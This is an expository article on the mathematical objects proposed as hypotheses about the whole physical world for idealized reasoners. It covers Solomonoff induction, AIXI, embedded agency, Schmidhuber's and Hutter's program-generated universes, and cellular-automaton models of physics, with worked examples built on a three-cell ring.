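# Mathematical objects proposed as physical world hypotheses for artificial reasoners

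## What it means to have a hypothesis about a world and not about observations

A world hypothesis is a mathematical object meant to describe a physical world completely, without setting any part aside as an observer's input or output. The idea belongs to the theory of ideal reasoners, which asks how a mind with unlimited computing power should learn from experience. The standard answer, Solomonoff induction, instead uses observation hypotheses, which are programs that print only what the learner observes, bit by bit. Such a program can predict every observation correctly without specifying what kind of world produced them. Some researchers want a reasoner whose hypotheses describe a world that contains the reasoner, so they must decide what kind of mathematical object a world is. The candidates include programs that print everything that ever happens, grids of cells that update by a local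 rule, causal graphs, sets of states with a law of motion, and joint beliefs about physics and computations.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, a learner receives a sequence of bits and, before each one, states the probability that it will be a 1. The hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a universal one can imitate all the others. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a universal machine as one that has, for every machine T, a string p such that, when fed p followed by x, it computes what T would compute from x alone. The programs therefore cover every computable way in which the observations could arise.

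Before any data arrive, a program of L bits has weight 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight. This preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the same prior as a universal machine running on coin flips, since L tosses produce a particular L-bit program with probability 2^-L. The total weight cannot exceed 1 because no valid program is the beginning of another.

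*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a learner that eliminates every program that fails to print the bit that has just arrived, then predicts the next bit from the weights of the remaining programs. Suppose the learner has seen 010010 and only two programs remain, with lengths invented for this example. One is 20 bits long and repeats 010 forever. The other is 25 bits long and prints 010010 and then zeros forever. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer. Both print 0 next, but after that the shorter prints 1 and the longer prints 0, so the learner assigns probability 32/33 to a 1 in that position. In the full scheme, infinitely many programs remain, and the learner sums over all of them.

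Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if some computable probability distribution generates the bits, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities. But no computer can run the method. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the reason to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. A learner that masters every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable.

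In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the scheme to actions and called the resulting agent AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and a numerical reward. The weights are again 2^-L. AIXI works out what each course of action would lead to under every program that fits the past, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this framework today's best understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. But it also points out that AIXI cannot regard itself as part of any environment it considers, because AIXI is uncomputable and its hypotheses are all computable.

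### A reasoner inside its world

Both schemes put a wall between the learner and everything else. Soares pictures observations coming in through one slit in the wall and actions going out through a second, which Hutter added. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons, and never supposes that the game is simulating the player.

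In Soares's "Heating Up" game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It may take one, or it may crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires a very long computation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The outcome therefore depends on how much the agent computes as well as on what it does. AIXI's environments receive only its actions, so no pairing of an agent with such an environment reproduces the game.

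A hypothesis about a world describes atoms, cells, or whatever that world consists of, without labeling any part of it as what the reasoner sees. The reasoner may occur in it once, many times, or not at all. Comparing such a description with experience requires a bridge rule, which links states of the physical world to the reasoner's observations. Hutter's version is a pair of programs, one that writes out a world's history and one that extracts what a single observer in it sees. The essay *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* points out that a rule for reading observations off a clump of dust is about as hard to specify as a rule for reading them off a computer. A Solomonoff-style agent would therefore find it about equally plausible, before observing anything, that it is a robot or a random clump of dust in outer space.

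The older scheme predicts so well that hypotheses about a world may seem unnecessary. Even if the world is not computable, the learner's total loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on that predictor's prior weight. Demski and Garrabrant accept this but reply that the guarantee covers only predictions. If the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses, its estimates of unobserved quantities can be bad, and it can fail to identify causal structure. These failures hardly matter for a learner that only has to forecast its camera image.

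Whether a hypothesis describes the world or only observations matters a great deal for an agent with goals outside its own senses. Soares imagines an agent whose task is to make diamond, which one can define as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. To judge a plan, the agent has to find the carbon atoms in its hypothesis. A program that prints camera images may well simulate atoms, but nothing in Solomonoff's formalism marks which part of the computation represents them.

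### Soares's three open questions

Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what Solomonoff's problem would become for an agent computed by its own environment, a problem called naturalized induction. Solomonoff had to specify a set of possible environments, a way to score the learner on each, and a distribution of weights over the set. Soares found that all three are open questions when the agent is no longer separate from its environment.

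The other questions depend on the question about the set. Almost no Turing machine contains a given learning algorithm, so it would be odd to test the algorithm against all of them. One could restrict the test to machines that contain it, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a machine to "embed" an algorithm. The set must also include the actual world, which makes it a set of "possible realities", and Soares asks what structure that is. The Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but this only weakly supports using the set of all Turing machines, because physicists of earlier centuries had equally good grounds to think the world was Newtonian. A reasoner meant to go beyond its makers' science should not have their physics built into its list of possibilities.

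Scoring is also harder for an agent inside the world. Solomonoff's learner is scored on how well it predicts the next bit, but an agent inside the world can build new sensors or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and it is unclear whether either should raise its score. The weights should favour simple worlds, but simplicity must be defined for whatever objects the possible realities turn out to be, and program length can measure it only if those objects are programs.

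Soares also argues that a scaled-down Solomonoff inductor is inadequate. An inductor that considers only programs shorter than some length l that run for at most t steps between observations must itself run for more than t steps per observation to go through them all. Any world that computes the inductor must then also run for more than t steps per observation, so the inductor excludes every such world and gives probability zero to its own existence.

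How much this matters depends on what the hypotheses are for. The inductor may still predict well, because some fast program may print the right observations without simulating the world behind them, but all its hypotheses are false as claims about which world is real. The problem comes from the limit on running time, not the limit on length, since a short program can describe a vast world. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Such an agent needs a theory of logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what it already believes.

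Work since 2015 has made more progress on fitting the agent into its own hypotheses than on saying what a world is. Wyeth and Hutter studied "joint AIXI", which treats its own actions as data to explain along with its percepts. They proved that it can fail even when the environment just returns each action as the next percept. For some maliciously chosen sequence of actions, its predictions never settle on the right answer, though they do not know whether the agent would choose such a sequence. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further by having one program describe agent and environment together. They use a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about machines that consult the same device, and that answers at random where a definite answer would be contradictory. The oracle allows the agent's hypotheses to include the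 true "universe", but only if the agent has unlimited computing power.

That universe is still a probability distribution over sequences of the agent's actions and percepts, so the input and output channels remain. Meulemans and colleagues also set aside the case in which the environment alters the agent's policy. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) comes closer to a world hypothesis, since its environment is a computation whose state transitions also simulate the agent. However, it still describes the agent's capabilities by input and output strings.

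### Four demands on a candidate

A mathematical object used as a world hypothesis should at least belong to a class that can contain our world. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* lists possibilities for testing how wide that class must be, including time travel and hypercomputation, which is computation that no Turing machine can perform. Sterkenburg likewise finds it hard to evaluate the thesis that nature is computable.

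The class also needs a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a weight so that the total is finite. *Algorithmic priors and human nature* (Pruss, 2026) describes a method for constructing one that does not depend on observations. The method generates descriptions at random, symbol by symbol, until an end marker comes up, and keeps only those that pick out exactly one situation. The probability of a situation is the chance that a random description describes it. This method conflicts with the aim of having a wide class, because there are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers. If the state of a world can involve arbitrary real numbers, most such worlds have no description and receive no weight.

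Pruss's recipe adds together all the descriptions of one situation, so it presupposes a criterion for when two hypotheses are the same. A world's multiplicity is the number, or total weight, of the descriptions that stand for it, and a prior can favour a world merely because it has many descriptions. Neither Soares's questions nor Bensinger's list of subproblems includes the need for such a criterion. The problem hardly arises for hypotheses about observations, because two programs that print the same bits make the same predictions and the learner can add their weights.

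Finally, one must be able to locate the reasoner in the object, or establish that the reasoner is absent, and derive its observations using a bridge rule. Bensinger asks for reasonable priors over bridge rules and a way to handle worlds that contain several copies of the reasoner. Demski and Garrabrant wonder whether this is the right structure. They use the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "views from nowhere" for hypotheses that present a world as if from outside, and remark that babies do not seem to learn that way.

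### A world of three cells

A world of three cells illustrates these demands. The cells form a ring, with cell 3 next to cell 1, and each holds a 0 or a 1. At every step the whole pattern moves one place to the right, and the value in cell 3 moves to cell 1. A history is everything that happens in a world, from start to end or without end. In this world the starting state determines the whole history, so there are eight histories, and each repeats after at most three steps.

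| Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Cell 1 at the first three moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 100 | 010 | 001 | 100 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 010 | 001 | 100 | 010 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 001 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 110 | 011 | 101 | 110 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 011 | 101 | 110 | 011 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 101 | 110 | 011 | 101 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 1, 1, 1 |

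The ring is far too small to hold a reasoner, but one cell can stand in for a sensor. "Read cell 1" and "read cell 2" are then two possible bridge rules. Suppose the observations repeat 010 forever. The history that starts from 001 produces them if the sensor is cell 1, and so does the history that starts from 100 if the sensor is cell 2. A program that outputs 010 over and over also produces them, without describing a ring.

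An isomorphism is a one-to-one translation between two objects that preserves all the structure we take them to have. Suppose a second ring is like the first except that its patterns move to the left. Exchanging cells 1 and 3 turns every history of the first ring into a history of the second, and preserves which cells are neighbours, what they hold and the order of events. The two rings are isomorphic if that is all the structure there is, but not if the structure also includes a fixed direction around the ring. If we ignore the cells and keep only the eight states, with an arrow from each to its successor, the ring is isomorphic to any set of eight objects whose arrows form two loops of three and two loops of one.

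A symmetry is a transformation of a world's description that turns every history the laws allow into another allowed history. Rotating the ring by one place is a symmetry, and it turns the history that starts from 100 into the one that starts from 010. Whether those are two worlds or one world under two descriptions again depends on what structure we take the ring to have. Exchanging 0 and 1 everywhere is also a symmetry. Exchanging cells 1 and 3 is not a symmetry, because it turns the sequence 100, 010, 001 into 001, 010, 100, and in a ring that moves patterns to the right, 001 must be followed by 100. The same exchange is therefore an isomorphism between two rings with different laws, but it is not a symmetry of either ring.

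## Programs that output the whole history of a universe

Solomonoff's programs output what a learner observes. The most direct way to turn them into hypotheses about the world is to have them output everything that happens in it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1997, and Marcus Hutter later added a second program that finds the observer in the output.

### Schmidhuber's computed universes

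In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible universe on one big computer. "Possible" means computable, which for Schmidhuber involves time advancing in discrete steps and a finite number of bits describing the state of the universe at each step. The computer is a universal Turing machine that writes 0s, 1s and commas on a one-way output tape. The string before the first comma describes the state at the big bang, the next string describes the state one step later, and so on. A program that stops printing gives a finite universe.

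The program's running time does not affect the history it outputs. The machine may need a trillion instructions to get from one state to the next, but neither state records them, so the inhabitants would not notice a delay.

One machine can also run all the programs by dovetailing. The first program gets every second step, the second program gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Each program gets infinitely many steps, so every state of every computable universe eventually appears. The program that organizes this is very short, but most single histories have no short program. There are 3^n strings of n symbols but fewer than 3^(n-c) programs with fewer than n-c symbols, so fewer than one history in 3^c can be shortened by more than c symbols. Schmidhuber concludes that computing all universes takes a shorter program than computing one arbitrary universe. The physicist Max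 Tegmark argues similarly that a trivial program lists all the whole numbers, while a typical large number takes many bits to specify. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) sets out Tegmark's argument to criticize it.

If theories were judged only by how short their programs are, the program that generates every universe would rank above every ordinary theory of physics. But it would be useless for prediction because it does not specify which universe is ours. Schmidhuber's later paper *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) mentions sampling universes consistent with our own existence but treats observers informally.

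### Hutter's pair of programs

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, made the observer a formal part of the hypothesis. The method has four steps:

1. A program q runs on a universal Turing machine and outputs a history u, an infinite string of bits. In symbols, UTM(q) = u.
2. An observer program s runs on the same machine, with u as an extra input, and outputs the observations o. In symbols, UTM(s, u) = o.
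3. We compare the first t bits of o with the t bits that the observer has actually recorded, and discard the pair if a single bit differs.
4. Among the pairs that remain, we choose the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s), and run it further to predict what the observer will see next.

To avoid modeling a human being, Hutter takes the observer to be a video camera whose recordings go into one growing file. The program q contains the initial conditions and the law by which the world changes. The program s contains the camera's position, orientation and powers of perception. The machine can alternate between the two programs, switching from s to q whenever s needs a bit of u that q has not yet written, and returning to s once the bit appears.

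An example from astronomy shows why both lengths count. In a model with the Earth at the center, q gives the planets' positions roughly as astronomers see them, so s can be simple. With the Sun at the center, s has to convert positions relative to the Sun into positions in our sky. If both models fitted the astronomical tables of 1600 perfectly, the Sun-centered one would be better only if it saved more bits in q than the conversion added to s. If a model makes errors, Hutter adds a table of corrections and counts its length too.

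Hutter also estimates that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with gravity and some 20 measured constants, takes about three pages of formulas and definitions. He guesses that a C program to simulate a universe from them would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest program might be only a tenth as long.

Locating a person takes far fewer bits. There are about 10^22 stars now, and perhaps three times as many have ever existed. If we list them by date of creation, specifying the Sun's place takes about log2(3 × 10^22), or 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, or about 14 bytes. The extra bits needed to locate humanity at a random-looking place in a vast universe, instead of at the center of the world, are therefore negligible compared with what the larger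 theories explain.

However, those 111 bits only encode index numbers. To use them, s also needs a routine that recognizes stars, planets and people in the string u, and another that converts one person's nerve activity into o. Hutter leaves perception out of this estimate, and the full observer program could be much longer.

### A universe that contains every finite pattern

Hutter's clearest argument for counting s uses a universe he calls "All-a-Carte". Its program writes the whole numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, with no gaps between them. Every finite string of bits occurs somewhere in the output. If a finite string can record everything that happens in our universe, the output contains that record, and the program is only a few lines long. This universe would rank well above the Standard Model if only the length of q counted.

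It is hard to find anything in the list. For example, the first three moments of the three-cell ring that starts from 100 are 100, 010 and 001. Written together they make 100010001, which is 273 in binary. The pattern is therefore the 273rd number in the list, but writing 273 in binary takes the same nine bits. An observer program that locates our universe in the list likewise has to contain the whole record of our universe, which makes the combined length gigantic.

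The program that runs all programs does better. Its observer program has to specify which universe to read, but it can do this by including that universe's q, which makes the total only a constant number of bits longer than for the ordinary pair. Hutter (2011), in *Observer localization in multiverse theories*, presents locating the observer as both necessary and sufficient to stop a theory of everything from becoming a theory of nothing.

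### The ring as a printed history

The ring of three cells, whose pattern moves one place to the right at each step, fits Schmidhuber's format easily. Starting from 100, it produces the string 100,010,001,100,010,001 and so on forever. Here are two programs that print it.

```
Program A
state = "100"
repeat forever:
    print state, then a comma
    state = last symbol of state + first two symbols of state

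Program B
repeat forever:
    print "100,010,001,"
```

Only program A contains the law of the ring. If we replace 100 with 110 in its first line, it prints 110,011,101, which is another history the law allows. If we make the same replacement in program B, it prints 110,010,001, which the law forbids. Before these edits, both programs print the same history, so we can't tell from the output which program produced it. For someone who takes the history to be the world, both programs produce the same world and add to its weight in a universal prior. Someone who thinks the law is part of the world also has to check whether each program contains the law.

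An observer program for this history can be as simple as "print the second symbol of each state". It outputs 010010 and so on, the same observations that the previous section gave for a sensor at cell 2.

The printed string also has features that the ring may lack, such as an order of output. Nothing in the ring puts cell 1 before cell 2 at a given moment, but a tape has to list them in some order. Some orders don't work, since a one-way tape that first printed the whole endless history of cell 1 would never get to cell 2. Schmidhuber's program prints one complete state after another, which presupposes that the world has a single succession of moments. Hutter allows q to fill in the positions of u in any order, provided that it writes each position at most once, but the positions are still numbered.

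The string also needs an encoding, a rule for reading it, before it describes a particular ring. If we list the cells from right to left, the history that starts from 100 becomes 001,010,100. Under the usual left-to-right convention, the same string is a history of the other ring, in which patterns move to the left. Hutter has "some simple coding in mind", such as the data file of a three-dimensional film of the universe, and holds that the details do not matter. They matter little for prediction, because a short piece of code in s can translate one reasonable encoding into another. But a description of what the world is like must include the rule for reading the string, and neither q nor u contains it.

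A printed history also has a first symbol, even if the universe it describes has no first moment. Every state of the ring has a predecessor, so the ring could have been turning forever. Starting the printout at 100, 010 or 001 then gives three different strings for the same world. Hutter pads the string of a finite universe with zeros, so if the encoding also uses zeros for empty space, a universe that ends can have the same string as one that becomes empty and stays empty forever. Schmidhuber's format avoids this because a program for a finite universe stops printing.

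### Whether a program refers to anything

One can object that a program is a list of instructions and does not describe anything outside the computer. The same instruction to multiply two numbers could calculate force from mass and acceleration, or electrical power from current and voltage. Machine code lacks the surrounding text that explains the symbols in a physics textbook, and names like MASS in the source code help human readers but do not affect what the program does.

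Hutter's answer is to connect the program to the world only by comparing two strings of bits, one produced by the observer program and the other by the camera. We need only be able to tell whether they are the same. Hutter accepts the consequence that a string of bits is the only observation, and that we construct every higher-level concept from it, including that of a physical object.

This is enough for prediction, but it does not determine what the history u describes, or even whether u describes anything beyond observations. For any pair (q, s) that fits the data, we can write a new q that runs the old q and s internally and prints only o, and a new s that copies its input. The new pair makes the same predictions and is longer by at most a constant that does not depend on how complicated the original world was. Its "history" is only the stream of observations, so the supposed world hypothesis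 has become a hypothesis about observations.

Hutter suggests that a non-trivial q in the best pair might count as evidence for an objective reality. Since an observation-only pair is never worse by more than the overhead, that evidence would depend on a limited number of bits, and the number depends on the choice of universal machine. Soares's diamond-making agent, which must find carbon atoms in its hypothesis, would need a stronger reason to trust the division between q and s.

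### Continuous, random and uncomputable physics

A program prints discrete bits, but established physics treats space and time as continuous. Hutter addresses this with the example of a universe of tiny balls moving in continuous space. He numbers the points in space and time with rational coordinates, then writes a 1 for each point inside a ball and a 0 for every other point. The resulting string describes the universe exactly, because every ball contains rational points and these determine its boundary. Hutter says the same approach works for every space that occurs in established physics.

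The reply shows that a string can encode a continuous world, but not that a program can print the string. If the balls can start anywhere, there are more possible arrangements than programs, so most of the strings are uncomputable. Hutter also borrows an argument from Schmidhuber's work of 2000. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic, implies that standard set theory, if consistent, has a model with only countably many elements, so every physical theory expressible in set theory has one too. But a countable model need not be computable. The problem is milder for physical constants, because observations have limited accuracy and finitely many digits of each constant are enough to account for them.

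Schmidhuber points out that q can store the outcomes of chance events, using few bits for likely outcomes and many for unlikely ones, so the description of a noisy history can still be much shorter than the history itself. This works up to any given date, but if the universe is infinite and truly random, no finite program prints its whole history and nothing else. A program could instead print every possible outcome, as in the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, and s would then have to locate the right branch. Schmidhuber also takes seriously the possibility that the apparent noise comes from a short program, as the digits of π do.

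Hutter's own extension replaces the single history with a probability distribution Q over histories, and the observer program with a distribution S(o|u), the probability of observing o in history u. The probability of the observations is then P(o) = Σ S(o|u)Q(u), summed over all histories, and the quantity to minimize becomes

Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log2 P(o)|.

The last term is the number of bits needed to record what happened, given the probabilities. A theory on which the observations are fair coin flips has a very short Q but needs one bit in the last term for every bit observed. If the observations are the binary digits of π, a program that computes π gives a larger total at first but a smaller one once enough digits have been observed. The extension accommodates quantum theory, though the last term becomes huge, but it also changes the hypothesis into a law that assigns probabilities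 to histories without specifying which one is actual.

The assumption that the world is computable is harder to defend. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) calls the existence of a program for our universe an open question, on a par with the existence of a theory of everything. Hutter lists computability among the assumptions and does not argue that it must hold. Schmidhuber's 2000 paper weakens this assumption by using machines that may go back and overwrite their output, so the history is whatever the output eventually settles on. Such machines can describe many more universes, but they still have only countably many programs, and Soares's warning against building present-day physics into the list of possible worlds also applies to them.

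*The universe as quantum computer* (2013) argues that the universe is implausible as a classical digital system because classical computers cannot reproduce quantum effects efficiently. This counts against the idea that a classical computer is actually running our universe, but not against q as a description of it, since neither Schmidhuber's universal prior nor Hutter's criterion penalizes slow programs.

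### The Standard Model on a lattice

To write Hutter's ten pages of code, someone must be able to turn the equations of the Standard Model into a program. Hutter concedes that it is not obvious how to do this, and that the combined axioms are probably inconsistent. Physicists usually calculate with the model by treating the interactions between particles as small corrections. That method fails for the mass of the proton, which comes mainly from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons inside it. Physicists have instead explained the proton's mass quantitatively by replacing continuous spacetime with a lattice, a grid of points, and computing the interactions directly.

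Fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons and quarks, make it difficult to put the whole Standard Model on a lattice. The theory is chiral, meaning the weak force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed fermions. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) explains that the most natural way to put a left-handed fermion on a lattice also produces an unwanted right-handed partner. Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a construction, known as overlap fermions, that keeps only the left-handed one. It did not specify a quantity called the phase, and how to specify it for the full Standard Model remained an open problem for more than 25 years.

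OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* describes a strategy that the physicist Nathaniel Craig proposed in October 2026. Craig could not prove that it worked in every case it had to cover, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof. The result is a candidate definition of the model on a lattice. The full model in continuous spacetime still has no definition that goes beyond small corrections, and physicists do not know whether the theory is mathematically well defined, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *困扰物理学界50多年的难题，科学家靠GPT-6 Astra给出新方案* (2026). OpenAI's AI has proved that a simpler theory, pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, exists as a mathematical object. This theory describes force carriers without any matter particles. The proof passed the tests set by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence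 of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

Craig's work weakens the objection that known physics cannot be formulated on a lattice. It does not supply Hutter's q, because the Standard Model leaves out gravity and, as a quantum theory, gives probabilities for what happens. It would fit Hutter's probabilistic version better than the original.

### Universes that include the agent

Unlike Hutter's camera, the agents in two papers from 2025 act as well as observe. Meulemans and colleagues define a "universe" as a probability distribution over an agent's actions and percepts, which they divide into two parts. The agent part is the probability of the next action given the past, and the environment part is the probability of the next percept given the past and the latest action. The agent starts with prior weights over many such universes and updates them by Bayes' rule after each percept and each of its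 own actions. Its actions are therefore evidence about which universe it is in. For instance, if one program has produced several similar agents, an agent's own choice is evidence about the others' choices.

In Hutter's notation, such a universe describes an enlarged o, with no separate underlying u. For example, on the three-cell ring, one agent might act through cell 1 and sense cell 2, while another acts through cell 2 and senses cell 3. If the ring starts from 100, the first agent's history is 10, 01, 00 and the second agent's is 00, 10, 01. By this definition, the agents are in two different "universes", although they share one ring. Neither history covers all three cells. Meulemans and colleagues allow a universe to contain many agents, but they describe it from one agent's point of view and sum over what the others see.

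Joint AIXI may fail to learn that the environment copies its actions, but Wyeth and Hutter show that this depends on whether the agent rescales its probabilities. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps supplying percepts, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

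A 2012 proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring comes closer to a world hypothesis in the sense used here. In its most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the rest of the machine can read and overwrite those bits. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this version seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Soares objects that the proposal requires a probability distribution that already expresses the designer's beliefs about the environment, so it gives little help in deciding which universes to consider or how to weigh them.

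## Cellular automata as models of physics

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each with finitely many states, that all update at once by the same local rule. Its definition therefore includes places and a single law that holds throughout, whereas programs of the kind Schmidhuber and Hutter proposed can print any computable string, whether or not it describes a world with these features. Since the 1960s, several computer scientists and physicists have proposed that our universe is a cellular automaton or something close to one.

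### What the definition fixes

Toffoli and Margolus (1990), in *Invertible Cellular Automata*, build the definition from these parts:

- The lattice is a regular grid of sites in any number of dimensions. It represents space, and each site holds one cell.
- The state alphabet is a finite set of states, such as 0 and 1. A configuration gives every cell a state.
- The neighbourhood X is a finite list of relative positions, such as "one place to the left", and is the same for every cell.
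- The table f gives a cell's new state for every combination of states in its neighbourhood. The neighbourhood and the table together make up the local rule.
- The global map applies the local rule to all cells at once and so turns each configuration into the next.

If q_i is the state of cell i, its next state is f(q_{i+X}). A run consists of a rule and one configuration, which together determine every later configuration. In the three-cell ring, for example, each cell's neighbourhood is the cell one place to its left, and the table copies that cell's state.

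As a world hypothesis, a run of a cellular automaton specifies which places are close together. It also limits how fast anything can spread, because a cell can affect only nearby cells in one step. The same law applies at all places and times, so a program that just prints a stored list of states does not count as a rule. The amount of computation is also fixed, at one use of the rule table per cell per step, whereas Schmidhuber's format leaves it open.

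A cellular automaton's rule always has a finite description, but most starting configurations of an infinite grid do not, so a universal prior gives no weight to the runs that begin from them.

### The Game of Life

The best-known cellular automaton is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Its cells form a square grid, and each is live or dead. A cell's neighbours are the eight cells that touch it, including those at the corners. A live cell stays live if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. Every other cell is dead at the next step. These rules determine all 2^9 = 512 entries in the full table, one for each combination of states of a cell and its neighbours.

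The pattern below is a glider. Live cells appear as # and dead cells as dots, and all cells outside the picture are dead.

```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the glider's top cell dies because it has only one live neighbour. The cell at the left end of the second row becomes live because it touches three live cells, the top cell and two in the bottom row. After four steps, the original shape reappears one place lower and one place to the right. The glider moves across the grid although no cell moves, and the rule contains no reference to gliders.

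Patterns like this can carry signals. *Physics-like models of computation* (Margolus, 1984) describes how moving digits in Life can perform all the logical operations of a computer, given a suitable starting configuration. Life is therefore universal, like some Turing machines.

### Rules that run backwards

Conway's Game of Life often destroys information. A single live cell surrounded by dead ones disappears in one step, so an empty grid has many possible pasts. *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* points out that no machinery elsewhere on the grid could ever detect that the cell had been there.

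A cellular automaton is reversible if every configuration has exactly one predecessor. The known laws for particles and fields lose no information, which suggests that an automaton modeling physics should be reversible. In *Simulating Physics with Computers* (1982), Richard Feynman describes classical physics as local, causal and reversible. Calculating the future requires two pieces of information at each point, either position and momentum or the positions at two different times. Reversible laws are consistent with the fact that broken eggs do not reassemble, because the information about the whole egg can survive in the motions of many molecules.

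Researchers long doubted that reversible automata could do anything interesting. According to Toffoli and Margolus, for many years every history of the most interesting known example repeated within two steps, and Burks conjectured that none could be universal. Toffoli disproved this in 1976 by showing that every universal automaton fits inside a reversible one with one more dimension.

A simple way to make a reversible rule is the second-order construction, which uses the two most recent moments:

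Q(x, t+1) = Q(x, t−1) + F(the neighbours of x at time t).

Here Q(x, t) is the value of cell x at time t. The function F can be anything, because we can always recover the earlier value by subtracting F from the later one. For example, take a ring of three cells that hold 0 or 1, let F be the sum of a cell's two neighbours, and count 1 + 1 as 0. If the first two moments are 000 and 100, the history is

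000, 100, 011, 111, 011, 100, 000, 100, and so on.

F alone loses information, since it maps both 000 and 111 to 000, but the whole rule loses none. The pattern 011 leads to 111 once and to 100 another time, so the complete state of this world is a pair of successive patterns. This matches Feynman's remark about positions at two times.

Another method divides the grid into blocks, such as two by two cells, and updates each block using a one-to-one table. Applying the table in reverse undoes the step. The block boundaries shift before the next step, since otherwise nothing could leave its block. Margolus found a very simple universal rule of this type in 1983, inspired by a model of computation that uses colliding billiard balls.

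In a reversible world, the state at any moment determines the entire past and future, so the world needs no first moment.

### From Zuse to 't Hooft

In 1969 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse published *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space"). According to Earth Magazine's *Geologic Column*, the book proposed that the motion of a particle such as an electron is a calculation, and that the universe may be one enormous machine with finitely many states. Zuse had arrived at what were essentially cellular automata independently of John von Neumann and Stanisław Ulam, who are usually credited with them.

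In *Finite Nature*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin assumes that every finite volume of space and time contains a finite amount of information. He concludes that the world is fundamentally a cellular automaton and calls the resulting physics "digital mechanics". The cells would be between 10^-13 and about 10^-33 centimetres apart. Near the lower limit, an electron would be a structure spread over more than 10^60 bits. The rule would probably be second-order and would conserve information, which he measures as log2(n) for a history that repeats after n states. The three-cell history above repeats after six states, so it conserves about 2.6 bits.

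In Fredkin's view, quantum events look random only because we cannot predict them. He argues that every region already computes its own future as fast as it can, while information arrives from all sides, so nothing inside the universe could do the calculation sooner.

Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) uses simple automata to argue that short rules can produce very complicated behaviour. One of them, Rule 110, has a single line of two-state cells, and Matthew Cook proved it universal. In Wolfram's model of physics, as Aaronson's *Book Review* (2002) describes it, space is a network rather than a grid. Every point has three connections, and deterministic rules replace small pieces of the network with others. Space has dimension D if the number of points within n steps of a given point grows as n^D. Particles are tangles in the network. Wolfram later developed this into a broader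 model based on rewriting graphs.

In *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, the physicist Gerard 't Hooft (2014) tries to show how an automaton could look quantum mechanical. Quantum mechanics describes a system by a superposition, a combination of states weighted by complex numbers called amplitudes. In 't Hooft's view, the universe is always in one definite state, and superpositions are only a tool for calculation.

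The loop 100, 010, 001 of the three-cell ring is an instance of 't Hooft's "cogwheel model". If we treat its three states as perpendicular directions in a quantum state space, one step of the ring is a rotation U that takes each direction to the next. U multiplies each of three superpositions of these states by a factor e^(-iE), where E is 0, 2π/3 or 4π/3. In quantum mechanics these values of E are energies, in units set by the duration of a step. The ring therefore has three equally spaced energy levels, like an atom in a magnetic field, although it is never in any of the three superpositions that have those energies.

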